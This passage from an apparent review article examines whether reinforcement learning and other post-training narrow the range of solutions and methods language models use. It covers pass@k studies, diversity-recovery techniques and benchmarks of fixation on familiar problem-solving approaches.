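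Losses exceed gains in every row. Some gains and losses would appear even if training did nothing, because a model that solves a problem once in several thousand attempts may solve it in one batch and not in the next. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses. It can't plausibly account for 48 gains against 175 losses, though it could easily account for the differences in the last three rows.

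ProRL's ratio of lost to gained problems also looks worse than it is. The starting model had solved 2,563 problems and missed 841. After training, the model failed on 6.8% of the problems it had solved before and solved 5.7% of those it had missed. Those rates are similar, so coverage fell mostly because the model started with three times as many solved problems as unsolved ones.

A solution that seems lost may only have become rare. If a model fails a problem 256 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 1.2% (the 95% upper limit). After 8,192 failures, the limit is about 0.04%. A solution that rare is lost for most purposes, but further training might still make it more common.

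Most of the starting models in the table had already learned from a stronger reasoning model's answers, so the comparison mainly concerns reinforcement learning after SFT. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset once with SFT and once with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On Minerva, the DAPO model got 41% of its first answers right, against 36% for the SFT model. With 256 attempts per problem, the SFT model solved 67% of the problems, the starting model 63% and the DAPO model 55%. SFT kept or increased coverage on all six tests, while DAPO reduced it on four. This suggests the loss comes from the training method and not just from the choice of problems.

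Wu and colleagues also found that the losses grow with training. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DAPO and tested it on olympiad problems. After 30 steps, it had gained 13 problems and lost 22. After 300 steps, it had gained 5 and lost 61.

Despite these losses, reinforcement learning can make a model much more reliable. On a hard graph-colouring task, the ProRL model's first answer was right 96% of the time, compared with 12% for the model it was trained from. Both models solved every instance when given 2,048 attempts, so ProRL's advantage matters most to people who can't generate and check thousands of answers.

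### Lucky guesses

Mathematics tests usually check only the final answer, so a model can get credit without solving the problem. Guessing has little effect on the score when the model gets one attempt, but a large effect when it gets hundreds. A model that guesses the correct answer 1 time in 100 has a 92% chance of guessing it at least once in 256 attempts (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶), so its expected pass@256 on that problem is 92%.

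Lucky guesses are especially likely on AIME, because its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that printed random numbers in that range would hit the right answer at least once in 64% of sets of 1,024 attempts and in almost every set of 8,192. Wu and colleagues report that the starting model for ProRL solved 93% of AIME 2024 within 8,192 attempts, while ProRL solved 83%. With that many attempts, we can't tell from these scores whether a model solved a problem or guessed the answer.

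Song and colleagues found that RLVR reduces the number of distinct final answers a model gives, so a trained model that cannot solve a problem is less likely to guess the right answer. Fewer lucky guesses could explain part of the apparent loss of coverage, including the decline during training.

Yue and colleagues checked whether rare correct answers came from valid reasoning. They took the arithmetic problems that a model got right in fewer than 5% of attempts and read its correct solutions. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 out of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 out of 25. On the hardest AIME problems that the models solved, the counts were 5 out of 6 for the base model, excluding one unclear case, and 4 out of 6 for the trained model. These samples are small, but they show that a base model's rare successes often come from valid reasoning.

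Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, changed the measure to CoT-Pass@K, which counts an answer only if both the final result and the written reasoning (the "chain of thought", or CoT) are correct. The estimator is the same as before, except that c is now the number of answers that pass both checks. There were too many solutions to read by hand, so an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged each one several times, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts on the hardest problems.

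They applied both measures to Qwen2.5-32B and to DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had trained from it. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as before. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead at every k up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The 2025 result is more convincing because that exam came out after the base model's training data ended, so the model can't have memorised the solutions. On MATH500 and AMC 2023 (another competition test), the trained model had little advantage, and on Minerva it had none.

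So for this pair of models, the choice of measure reverses the result on AIME. This seriously weakens the use of AIME curves as proof that RLVR destroys solutions. But the new measure is also biased, because it requires reasoning to be complete as well as accurate. A base model that uses a sound method but skips two steps may fail the check, while a trained model that writes out every step passes. Some of the gap could therefore be a difference in presentation. The gap persisted when Wen and colleagues accepted a solution only if all the judge's verdicts were favourable, but that rule guards against lenient verdicts, not against harsh verdicts on terse solutions.

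Wen and colleagues also offer a proof that GRPO favours correct reasoning. Let q be the share of sampled answers with correct reasoning, α the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right result, β the chance that flawed reasoning does, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group, an answer with correct reasoning has an expected advantage of (1 − q)(α − β)/σ. When α is greater than β, this is positive, so training makes correct reasoning more likely.

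The proof applies to one training question at a time and assumes that the model sometimes reasons correctly about it. So it doesn't rule out the two-problem example, in which correct reasoning becomes much more common on one problem and vanishes from the other. Flawed reasoning also persisted in practice. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model eventually answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its answers still contained reasoning mistakes.

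Programming provides a better test, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Yue and colleagues found the same crossing curves there, so lucky guesses can't account for the whole effect, though they make its size in mathematics hard to judge.

### Reinforcement learning that widened coverage

These results don't show that reinforcement learning must reduce coverage. Researchers at Nvidia suspected that earlier experiments had stayed within one subject and stopped before the model could explore much. For ProRL ("prolonged reinforcement learning"), they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual and periodically reset the reference copy of the model used in the KL penalty.

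The results were mixed. On three puzzle tasks, including a graph-colouring problem with 20 vertices, Wu and colleagues found that ProRL kept its lead over its starting model up to the largest number of attempts they show. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, ProRL got 28% of first answers right and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL solved 30% and the starting model 40%. Longer training brought some new problems within reach, but overall 48 were gained and 175 lost, as shown in the table. Several of ProRL's developers co-wrote *The Invisible Leash?*, so this isn't a hostile reading of their work.

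*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, June 2026) reported a much clearer expansion. GRPO learns nothing from a problem if every sampled answer is wrong. To address this, the researchers first let the model attempt each training problem up to 256 times to find the ones it solves rarely or never. A teacher model writes solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems, and the researchers fine-tune the model on these solutions. They then run ordinary GRPO on a mix of problems that is hard but still yields some correct answers. They run this cycle three times.

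Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the curriculum raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Of 538 problems that the starting models had failed to solve in 256 attempts, the curriculum made 226 solvable. After training, 350 problems were unsolved, which implies that 38 previously solved problems were no longer solved. Gains therefore outnumbered losses by nearly six to one, whereas Wu and colleagues found that losses outnumbered gains.

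Reinforcement learning can't account for all of the gain, because the teacher's solutions brought in reasoning from outside the model. Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation, meaning SFT on a stronger model's worked solutions, raises a model's pass@k above the base model's at every k. Cai and colleagues report no run with the teacher's solutions alone, so the contribution of each part is unknown. Still, their result shows that a few dozen well-chosen examples, combined with reinforcement learning, may be enough to widen coverage.

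Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B got only 15% of its first answers right on MATH500, even though Wen and colleagues trusted the same model to judge competition mathematics. A limit on answer length or a formatting problem could have lowered this score, and training that only fixed the formatting would then look like new ability. The problem counts are odd too. For one Qwen model, the pass@256 scores imply 53 unsolved problems, but the paper reports 86.

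The effect of ordinary RLVR varied widely between models, which isn't visible in the average. It raised Qwen3-8B's coverage on all three tests, by 24 points on AIME 2025, and lowered Llama 3.1's on all three, by 10 to 18 points. Whether RLVR makes a model lose solutions seems to depend heavily on the starting model, though Qwen3-8B was another of the models with oddly low starting scores.

A different kind of evidence comes from training a model on one subject and testing it on another. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (May 2026), Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model that Ai2 had already fine-tuned to follow instructions, and trained it on four kinds of logic puzzle and no mathematics. They then tested it on OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 olympiad-level problems.

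| Stage | First answer right | Solved within 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.5% | 16% |
| SFT on puzzle solutions | 2.7% | 23% |
| Then ordinary reinforcement learning | 2.8% | 29% |
| Or reinforcement learning with a novelty bonus | 3.2% | 36% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning barely changed the accuracy of the first answer and added six problems to coverage. If it had only made familiar solutions more frequent, accuracy should have risen and coverage should have stayed flat. The novelty bonus, which gives extra reward for correct answers that the model was unlikely to produce before reinforcement learning, added seven more problems.

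A difference of six problems out of 100 is small, however, and comes from one training run. Yue and colleagues often saw curves cross only after more than 32 attempts, so allowing more attempts might change the ranking. On an easier set of olympiad problems, SFT raised coverage from 34% to 72%, and ordinary reinforcement learning added just one point.

Maniparambil and colleagues also labelled each passage of the models' reasoning by its function, such as computing, checking, or proposing a hypothesis to test. On the olympiad problems, ordinary reinforcement learning cut the number of tentative hypotheses by 70% and the number of times the model abandoned a line of work by 80%. Runs of computing and checking roughly doubled in length. The model solved more problems while exploring less, so a change in coverage does not reliably indicate how flexibly a model works.

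All these results, for and against, come from open models that are small by current standards. Yue and colleagues and Wen and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion parameters, and Wu and colleagues tested models with up to 14 billion. The evidence that reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve comes from models with 1.5 to 8 billion. The leading commercial models are much larger and go through far more reinforcement learning, often on long tasks with tools, so the losses and gains may not carry over to them. Yue and colleagues suggest that more training and repeated interaction with an environment might overcome the limits they found.

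### Problems solved and ways to solve them

Pass@k measures whether a model solves a problem but not how. Suppose a base model can solve a problem by five methods, each of which works in 2% of its attempts. After training, it uses only one method, which succeeds 90% of the time. Its pass@k has risen at every k, even though it has lost four methods. The same change could happen on every problem in a test without any loss of coverage.

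In *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026) tried to count the different ways a model solves each problem. They sampled 256 answers to each problem from models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, separated the right answers from the wrong ones, and grouped answers whose texts overlapped heavily, counting each group as one reasoning path. The table gives the average number of correct paths per problem for 1.5-billion-parameter models on the three mathematics tests and 7-billion-parameter models on HumanEval.

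| Test | Base | Reinforcement learning only | SFT only | SFT, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 22.2 | 22.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 4.4 | 2.3 | 14.4 | 7.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 15.1 | 8.0 | 26.4 | 16.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 23.6 | 5.8 | 48.9 | 26.6 |

Reinforcement learning reduced the number of correct paths in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was AIME 2024 when training started from the SFT model, where the number barely changed. The number of wrong paths fell in all eight, often by much more. On AIME 2024, it fell from 88 to 46 when training started from the base model and from 82 to 23 when it started from the SFT model.

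The drop from the base model is striking because reinforcement learning usually produces more correct answers, and more answers should fall into more groups. The increase from SFT is harder to interpret because an SFT model that gets ten times as many answers right will show more correct paths even if its answers are no more varied than before.

Pass@k for a problem depends only on the total probability of a correct answer, not on how many paths lead to it. Losing correct paths therefore reduces coverage only when the remaining paths don't work on some other problem. Matsutani and colleagues suggest that the loss of correct paths explains why base models overtake trained ones at large k, but the five-method example shows that this doesn't follow.

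They also group solutions into paths by comparing strings of characters, so two write-ups of the same proof can count as two paths even though the method is the same, just as the reworded factoring proof scored as new on a lexical measure. A second analysis, which grouped individual sentences by meaning, gave a similar result. After reinforcement learning, the models' solutions passed through a small set of common steps more often, and after SFT they spread over more steps.

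Models that went through both stages ended with more correct paths than the base model on all four tests. This seems to conflict with the Olmo 3 study, where correct answers became more alike after full post-training, but that study left out the written reasoning. Matsutani and colleagues included it, which gives texts many more places to differ, and they counted groups among a larger number of correct answers. A model could well write out its reasoning in many different ways and still reach much the same solution.

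## Whether lost variety can be brought back

Suppose a base model solves a problem by an unusual method in 5% of its attempts, and after post-training the method doesn't appear in 256 attempts. The method may still turn up in a few thousand attempts, or only when the user asks for another way to solve the problem. In either case, post-training has only suppressed it. The method is lost if the model can't produce it under any reasonable prompt or number of samples.

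### How to tell suppression from loss

A researcher could tell these cases apart using a base model, its post-trained version, and a set of problems that each have several known methods. The table lists the results to expect from the post-trained model for a method the base model used occasionally.

| What the researcher does | Method is rare | Method appears on request | Method is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
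| Draws thousands of ordinary samples | Finds it a few times | Doesn't find it | Doesn't find it |
| Asks for a different method, or names this one | Usually finds it | Usually finds it | Doesn't find it, or finds botched attempts |
| Fine-tunes briefly on other problems that use it | It returns quickly | It returns quickly | It returns no faster than in a model that never had it |

The base model has to get the same prompts as the post-trained model, because a request for variety changes its answers too. A hint that explains a method in detail may teach the model that method, so the researcher should also give the hint to a similar model that never used it. Even thousands of samples without a method can't prove that the model has lost it.

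Improvement after training is ambiguous for a similar reason. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes training that strengthens behaviour the model could already produce, but rarely did, from cases where the model needs new information, tools or a different way of learning.

Published experiments each cover part of this design, and most of them deal with opinions, facts or stories rather than methods.

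### Taking the other side on request

Dierking and colleagues trained models towards one side of a value disagreement, then asked them to take the other. Each question describes an everyday choice, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open, and has two answers that express opposite values. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 in a separate run for each side of six value dimensions, then tested them on new questions, including some on topics left out of training.

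Default collapse means that a model concentrates on one perspective under a neutral prompt. In-context steerability is its ability to adopt a perspective when the prompt asks for it. A question counted as steerable only if the model gave the matching answer for each side it was told to take. Under SFT, default collapse was nearly complete within a small fraction of the first pass through the data, while steerability started high and fell as training continued. In the RLHF and DPO runs, steerability fell further when the KL penalty was weaker.

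The loss of steerability depended partly on the answer format. It came later in training when the models answered in their own words than when they picked from options, and some checkpoints that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it.

Dierking and colleagues then tested whether the models could still recognise which answer expressed a given view. On most questions where steering failed, recognition failed too, so they classify most of these failures as "can't" rather than "won't". But when they fine-tuned the final Llama models on recognition questions alone, a few updates raised both recognition and steerability from near zero to over 90% on new questions, while leaving the trained default mostly in place.

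The failures look more like a habit of giving the trained answer regardless of the question than like missing knowledge, so "can't" may be the wrong word for them. A question counted as recognised only if the model was right about both views, which random guessing would achieve about a quarter of the time. A score near zero means that the model kept choosing the trained answer whichever view the prompt described. The quick recovery also fits this interpretation.

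The experiment has some weaknesses. It trained each configuration only once, and its training was much more one-sided than ordinary post-training. The recognition prompts closely resembled the steering prompts, which may have helped the recovery. The scoring compared the probabilities of the letters A and B, but in three of the SFT runs both probabilities were close to zero.

Released models show a milder version of the problem. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) compared base and post-trained versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 on tasks where new information in the prompt should change the answer, such as predicting a person's survey answers from their earlier ones. The post-trained version was significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in 7. On general tests of ability, where examples in the prompt mainly help the model use abilities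 it already has, the post-trained version was worse in only 2 of 24 comparisons. One explanation the researchers suggest is that post-training creates expectations too strong for the prompt to override.

Sorensen and colleagues also fine-tuned the base models on data from more than 40 sources, where each training text contained many outputs from the same person or process. On new tasks, these models matched the base models' accuracy in 10 of 15 comparisons, beat it in 3 and fell short in 2. Fine-tuning can therefore preserve steerability if steerability helps the model fit the training data. However, they did not try to restore it in the post-trained models.

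### Questions a model used to get right

In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) counted the questions that a model answered correctly before a stage of training and wrongly after it. They covered nearly 30 pairs of models and 12 sets of multiple-choice questions.

Some right answers are lucky guesses, so the researchers subtract the number of right-to-wrong changes expected by chance. If a model scores 80% before training and 70% after it on questions with four options, about 6.7% of its first answers were lucky guesses. Their formula multiplies this by the 30% error rate after training, which gives 2 percentage points of right-to-wrong changes due to luck. This is probably too low, because a model that still doesn't know those answers would get three-quarters of them wrong the second time, or 5 percentage points.

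With that correction, instruction tuning usually made models forget less than 20% of the questions. Losses were worst in culture and general knowledge, while mathematics improved substantially. Reasoning training from a base model produced similar losses and larger gains in mathematics and logic. Larger models forgot less.

Even these counts overstate how much knowledge disappears. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct appeared to forget a lot in many subjects, but Harmon and colleagues read its answers and found that the main cause was its failure to follow the prompt. It sometimes wrote random text in several languages. A model specialised for programming might answer a question about a US president and then continue into code, which made the answer hard to extract. Adding a few examples to the prompt reduced the problem. The researchers accept that some of the knowledge they count as forgotten may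 still be in the model. Their measure also tests recall of facts, and a model can remember every fact it needs for a proof without ever trying that proof.

### Raising the temperature

Raising the temperature is the simplest remedy, but the evidence on whether it can recover variety lost in training is mixed. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier work for the view that it cannot. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), varying the temperature from 0 to 1.0 hardly changed the spread of answers from two models trained with DPO and survey data. This rules out low temperature as the cause of the narrowing. But a temperature of 1.0 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so the test doesn't show whether a higher temperature could reverse it.

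*When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) tested temperatures up to 1.3 with Qwen3-8B playing games. Higher temperatures made the original model's play considerably more varied but added much less variety after SFT. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026), a temperature of about 1.9 gave an OLMo model's text roughly the same entropy as its training data, but more of that text was unlike any real continuation.

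The best result from raising the temperature comes from programming, where tests can reject programs that don't work. In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026) sampled programs from a post-trained Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. When they raised the temperature from 0.8 to 2.6, the share of problems it solved within 100 attempts rose from 85% to 91% on HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval. The average difference between the syntax trees of its working programs rose from 0.07 to 0.18. Performance dropped steeply close to 3.0. Their main experiments excluded the least likely tokens at each step. If the temperature test did the same, that would help explain why the model still produced working code at such a high temperature.

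### Asking for several answers

Zhang and colleagues propose Verbalized Sampling, which changes the prompt instead. The prompt asks for, say, five jokes about coffee, each with a probability. They reason that a narrowed model gives the most typical response to any prompt, which is one particular joke if the prompt is "tell me a joke" but a varied set if the prompt asks for a distribution. Users can increase variety further by asking for answers with probabilities below some limit.

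In creative writing, Verbalized Sampling raised semantic diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level from ordinary prompts. The experiment on successive versions of Tülu 3 better separates suppression from loss. With Verbalized Sampling, the diversity of its poems was around 30% after every stage of post-training, compared with 45.4% for the base model and 10.8% for an ordinary prompt after DPO. The method therefore recovered a little over half of the drop from the base model. Diversity with Verbalized Sampling hardly changed during DPO, so nearly all of the drop under ordinary prompts at that stage was suppression. The diversity that Verbalized Sampling did not recover was already gone by the end of SFT, though some of it may have been off-topic text from the base model.

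Asking for several answers at once seems to matter more than asking for their probabilities. On a four-point scale, people rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 with ordinary prompts, 2.93 with a plain request for five jokes and 3.01 with Verbalized Sampling. For poems, the probabilities made more difference (1.90, 2.07 and 2.39). *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as a plain request for all possible answers, or somewhat worse. With GPT-4o and a limit of 100 answers, the plain request covered 93% of the valid answers to simple questions and the version with probabilities covered 87%.

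Asking a model for several answers lowered the quality of its creative writing, but larger models lost less quality and gained more variety. Zhang and colleagues also warn that quality falls when a single prompt asks for too many answers.

The experiment by Fithian and colleagues is most informative about alternative ways of solving a problem, which none of the work above tests. They had the Qwen3 model write five programs in sequence for each problem, showing it the earlier programs and asking for a different solution. They then fine-tuned the model on all five, with only the problem as the prompt for each. They didn't check whether the programs worked, and they didn't use any programs from a stronger model.

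| Measure | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | DS-1000 (data science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer right, before | 75.7% | 66.5% | 35.7% |
| First answer right, after | 73.5% | 64.8% | 29.3% |
| Solved within 100 attempts, before | 85.1% | 74.9% | 50.7% |
| Solved within 100 attempts, after | 96.0% | 87.4% | 63.2% |
| Difference between programs, before | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Difference between programs, on request | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
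| Difference between programs, after | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.31 |

The original model varied its programs five to nine times as much on request as it did by default, so most of the variety was there but suppressed. Fine-tuning on five programs that the model had written independently had little effect, so the gain came from the request, not the extra training. Coverage also rose on problems left out of training. On HumanEval+, a temperature of 2.6 had produced about half of the improvement in both coverage and program structure, so the paper's conclusion that temperature recovers coverage but not structure understates the effect of temperature.

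Fithian and colleagues show that a post-trained model can produce much more variety than it does by default, but they didn't test the base version of Qwen3, so they don't show that post-training caused the gap. A model asked for "a different solution" may also repeat the same idea in a contrived form, which a measure based on syntax trees would count as variety.

### Changing the training

A developer can also try to stop the narrowing before it happens. Springer, Advani and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Apple began *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) by measuring how narrowing changes with model size. They sampled stories from base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. A judging model labelled each story's location, genre, main character and five other features, and the researchers used the entropy of the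 labels to measure variety. Variety rose with size in the base models but fell in the post-trained ones. Asking for several stories at once helped but never closed the gap.

They attribute this to larger models fitting the fine-tuning data more closely, including its lack of variety. In their training runs, models that fit the data better or saw more examples were less varied. This agrees with the finding in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that fine-tuning moves a model towards the variety of its data.

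Annotation-anchored training separates choosing what to write about from the writing itself. During pretraining, short tags for attributes such as topic, setting and people precede each passage, so the model learns to produce a wide range of tags. During fine-tuning, the tags stay in the text but the loss excludes them, so the model learns only how to write a good answer given the tags. In use, the model first generates tags and then an answer that fits them.

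| Story diversity (entropy), by number of parameters | Base model | After ordinary SFT | After annotation-anchored training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 |

The method closed about 85% of the gap for the largest model, the figure Springer and colleagues highlight, and 73% and 56% for the smaller ones. Average scores on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed within about 1.4 points of ordinary SFT. The main drawback is that the developer has to annotate the pretraining data. Adding the tags only during fine-tuning left diversity much closer to that of ordinary SFT, so the method can't repair a model that was pretrained without them. The researchers suggest that tags could indicate a proof strategy in mathematics, which would make the method directly relevant to entrenchment, but they haven't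 tried this.

For RLVR, Song and colleagues add a bonus of 1/√N for an answer the model has given N times to the same question, so a new answer earns 1 and one given 100 times earns 0.1. This bonus alone helped the model solve more training questions but didn't reliably help on new ones, perhaps because it kept rewarding the model for revisiting wrong answers. Subtracting a constant from the bonus worked better. With a constant of 0.5, the model is rewarded for answers it has given fewer than four times and penalised for those it has given more than four times. Another version penalises an answer for every copy of it in the current group.

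Both improved versions beat ordinary GRPO at nearly every number of attempts up to 32, the largest number tested. The main exception was one Qwen model's first-answer accuracy early in training. The gain in variety was modest. In groups of eight answers to questions the model hadn't solved, GRPO gave 4.8 distinct answers and the group penalty gave 5.4. Since a mathematics question usually has one right answer, most of the extra answers must be wrong. The bonus keeps the model searching for new answers, but like inverse probability scaling, it doesn't encourage a second method that reaches the same answer.

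Other methods try to preserve what the model has already learned. Before reinforcement learning starts, *PRISM* (2026) teaches a model to vary its answers on demand, and it reports that this preserves variety during training in mathematics and programming. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) found that models lose abilities they gained earlier in the same run. Replaying old successful solutions reduced this forgetting and kept coverage higher, without lowering final first-answer accuracy. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) instead has the model occasionally retry problems it has mastered.

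Relearning can itself make a model worse at other problems. In *ReSI-Math* (2026), retraining a model on one problem raised its success there from 11 of 16 attempts to 16 of 16, but cut its success on a family of problems it had already mastered from 64 of 64 to 23 of 64.

### The third premise

The third premise, that the removed approaches are hard to recover, is mostly wrong about the narrowing measured so far. Suppression seems to account for at least half of that narrowing in poems and a larger share in programs, although the estimate for programs was made without a base model. The effect of model size also suggests suppression. Larger models forget fewer facts in post-training, but their writing narrows more, which would be odd if narrowing came mainly from erased knowledge.

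Real loss is most plausible for rare methods after long reinforcement learning, where models fail thousands of times on problems that their starting versions could solve. But the studies that counted those failures sampled with ordinary prompts, and repeated failure is weak evidence of loss. After Fithian and colleagues retrained the Qwen3 model on its own varied programs, it solved 244 of the 600 programming problems that it had failed 200 times in a row. It also failed 37 problems that it had solved before. Curriculum training also made many unsolved problems solvable, but it used a teacher's solutions, so it can't show that the model already had the ability.

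Lost variety is easy to recover only when someone asks for it. A user can request five different programs, or assign a different method to each of several copies of a model, but an agent on a long task makes hundreds of choices without anyone asking for an alternative. Fixation also requires that the model can produce a method on request but doesn't use it unprompted, so recovering variety by asking for it is consistent with fixation.

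## Fixation on a familiar approach

A model can start with the same method almost every time and still be flexible. Suppose a model knows two methods and starts with method A 90% of the time and method B 10% of the time. On a particular problem, A works in 10% of attempts and B in 80%. Given two attempts, the model solves the problem 27% of the time if it repeats its first method after a failure, and 82% of the time if it switches. Its first attempts are equally diverse in both cases, so their diversity can't show whether the model switches methods after a failure.

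*Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) finds that this kind of switching helps when a failure is evidence that the current method is worse than the alternatives, but can hurt when a good method fails through bad luck. The paper also notes that models trained with RLVR often abandon an unproductive derivation partway through an answer, typically after writing "wait". However, the Olmo 3 model trained on logic puzzles abandoned lines of work far less often after reinforcement learning.

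Most of the tests below use problems on which the usual method fails or does worse, but fewer show that the model can use a better method. None compares a raw base model with its post-trained version, though some come close.

### Practice problems in the prompt

*Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (Haq, Chhaya and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea behind Luchins's water jars to short sums. In 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, the 7s cancel, leaving 5 + 9. In 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?, the solver has to add up the left side and subtract 3. GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1 Instruct received six sums of each kind, either alone or after the six of the other kind.

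If practising the long method caused fixation, scores on the shortcut sums should have fallen afterwards. When the models reasoned step by step, scores rose from 50% to 66% for both Llama models and stayed at 66% for GPT-4o. Without step-by-step reasoning, one model's score fell and two rose, but each score is based on only six sums, so a single sum changes it by 17 points.

Even a fall in accuracy would have been hard to interpret, because the long method also gives the right answer to a sum that has a shortcut. Haq and colleagues also counted the steps in each correct solution. The models took three steps when told to reason step by step and one step otherwise, whatever they had practised. They took the extra steps because the prompt asked for them, although Haq and colleagues interpret those steps as a sign of a mental set.

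Three of the 12 answers in the printed answer key are also wrong, including 11 for 15 + 3 + 9 = 13 + ?, where the answer is 14. With that key, a perfect solver would score 5 out of 6 on the long sums and 4 out of 6 on the shortcut sums. Those are the highest scores in the paper, so GPT-4o may have solved every sum. The experiment is therefore no real evidence for or against fixation.

### Problems altered so that the usual method fails

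A better approach is to change a detail of a familiar problem so that the familiar method fails. For *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Huang, Guo and colleagues had 12 doctoral students rewrite each of 279 hard competition problems in two ways. Both versions make similarly small changes to the wording, but the original method still works on only one of them.

| Model | Original | Old method works | Old method fails |
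|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

The problems in the last column are also harder by design, so fixation can't explain the whole drop. Huang and colleagues read 20 errors and estimated that 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's came from applying a memorised technique where it no longer worked. On about a fifth of the altered problems, o1-mini failed after solving an easier version. If the 40% estimate holds for all these failures, fixation caused o1-mini to fail roughly 8% of the altered problems.

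In one of the problems, ten people sit at a round table and three are picked at random. The chance that the three sit next to one another is 1/12. In the altered version, the three present in a set order, and the second must sit next to both the first and the third, which lowers the chance to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the altered version in 10 of 20 attempts. In about three of the ten it got wrong, it fixated on the original problem and treated the new question as the same one.

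Riddles give a cleaner comparison, because removing the trick makes the question easier. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because his horse is called Friday. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the second Friday to Monday, so that the literal reading works. They made 30 such pairs of original and altered riddles and asked nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each question ten times. A hundred people also answered a few questions each.

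The models got 84.9% of the real riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. People did better on the altered riddles, with 80.5% right against 50.5% of the real ones. Of the models' errors on the altered riddles, 90.8% came from inventing a trick that wasn't needed. People looked for a trick in only 12% of the altered riddles, against 50% for the models, although both saw the question "How is this possible?", which invites the reader to look for one.

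Thinking modes were off, and the models had to give one answer with a one-sentence explanation, so they had almost no room to correct a wrong first idea. The chess players, by contrast, had unlimited time and were told to look for something better. The riddle results therefore show which approach the models produce first, and a model that reasons before answering might well drop it.

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces 100 medical questions meant to trigger fixation. In one, a patient takes a blood thinner, which usually suggests bleeding in the brain, but the patient was born without a brain. Five physicians averaged 66%, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 52%, DeepSeek-V3 50% and o1 48%. R1 is a reasoning model and V3 is a chat model, so the extra reasoning training apparently made little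 difference.

These questions have no ordinary versions for comparison, so it is hard to distinguish fixation from poor medical common sense. On a question about a patient with amputated limbs, o1 made up the claim that special cuffs can measure blood pressure on the forehead. This is a factual error, but fixation on the familiar step of taking the blood pressure again may have caused it. The models are also about two years old.

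### Reasoning models that override the question

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, tested whether training for long reasoning makes this worse. They altered 84 mathematics problems and wrote 80 puzzles that are trivial if read carefully. In one puzzle, the rabbits from the famous Fibonacci problem are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A reasoning model treated the infertility as temporary and calculated the usual Fibonacci numbers.

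Several of the models can answer with or without reasoning at length first. The table gives the share of first answers that were right.

| Model | Altered AIME, no thinking | Altered AIME, thinking | Puzzles, no thinking | Puzzles, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 43% | 30% | 68% | 37% |
| Qwen3-235B | 43% | 21% | 65% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51% | 47% | 73% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52% | 46% | 66% | 66% |

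The Qwen3 results are some of the best evidence of fixation in any model. The same network solves two-thirds of the puzzles in one mode and little more than a third in the other, so in the weaker mode it fails to use an ability it has. A judging model also found that, in thinking mode, Qwen3-32B nearly always registered the puzzle's conditions early in its reasoning, so it usually understood the question before drifting towards the familiar one.

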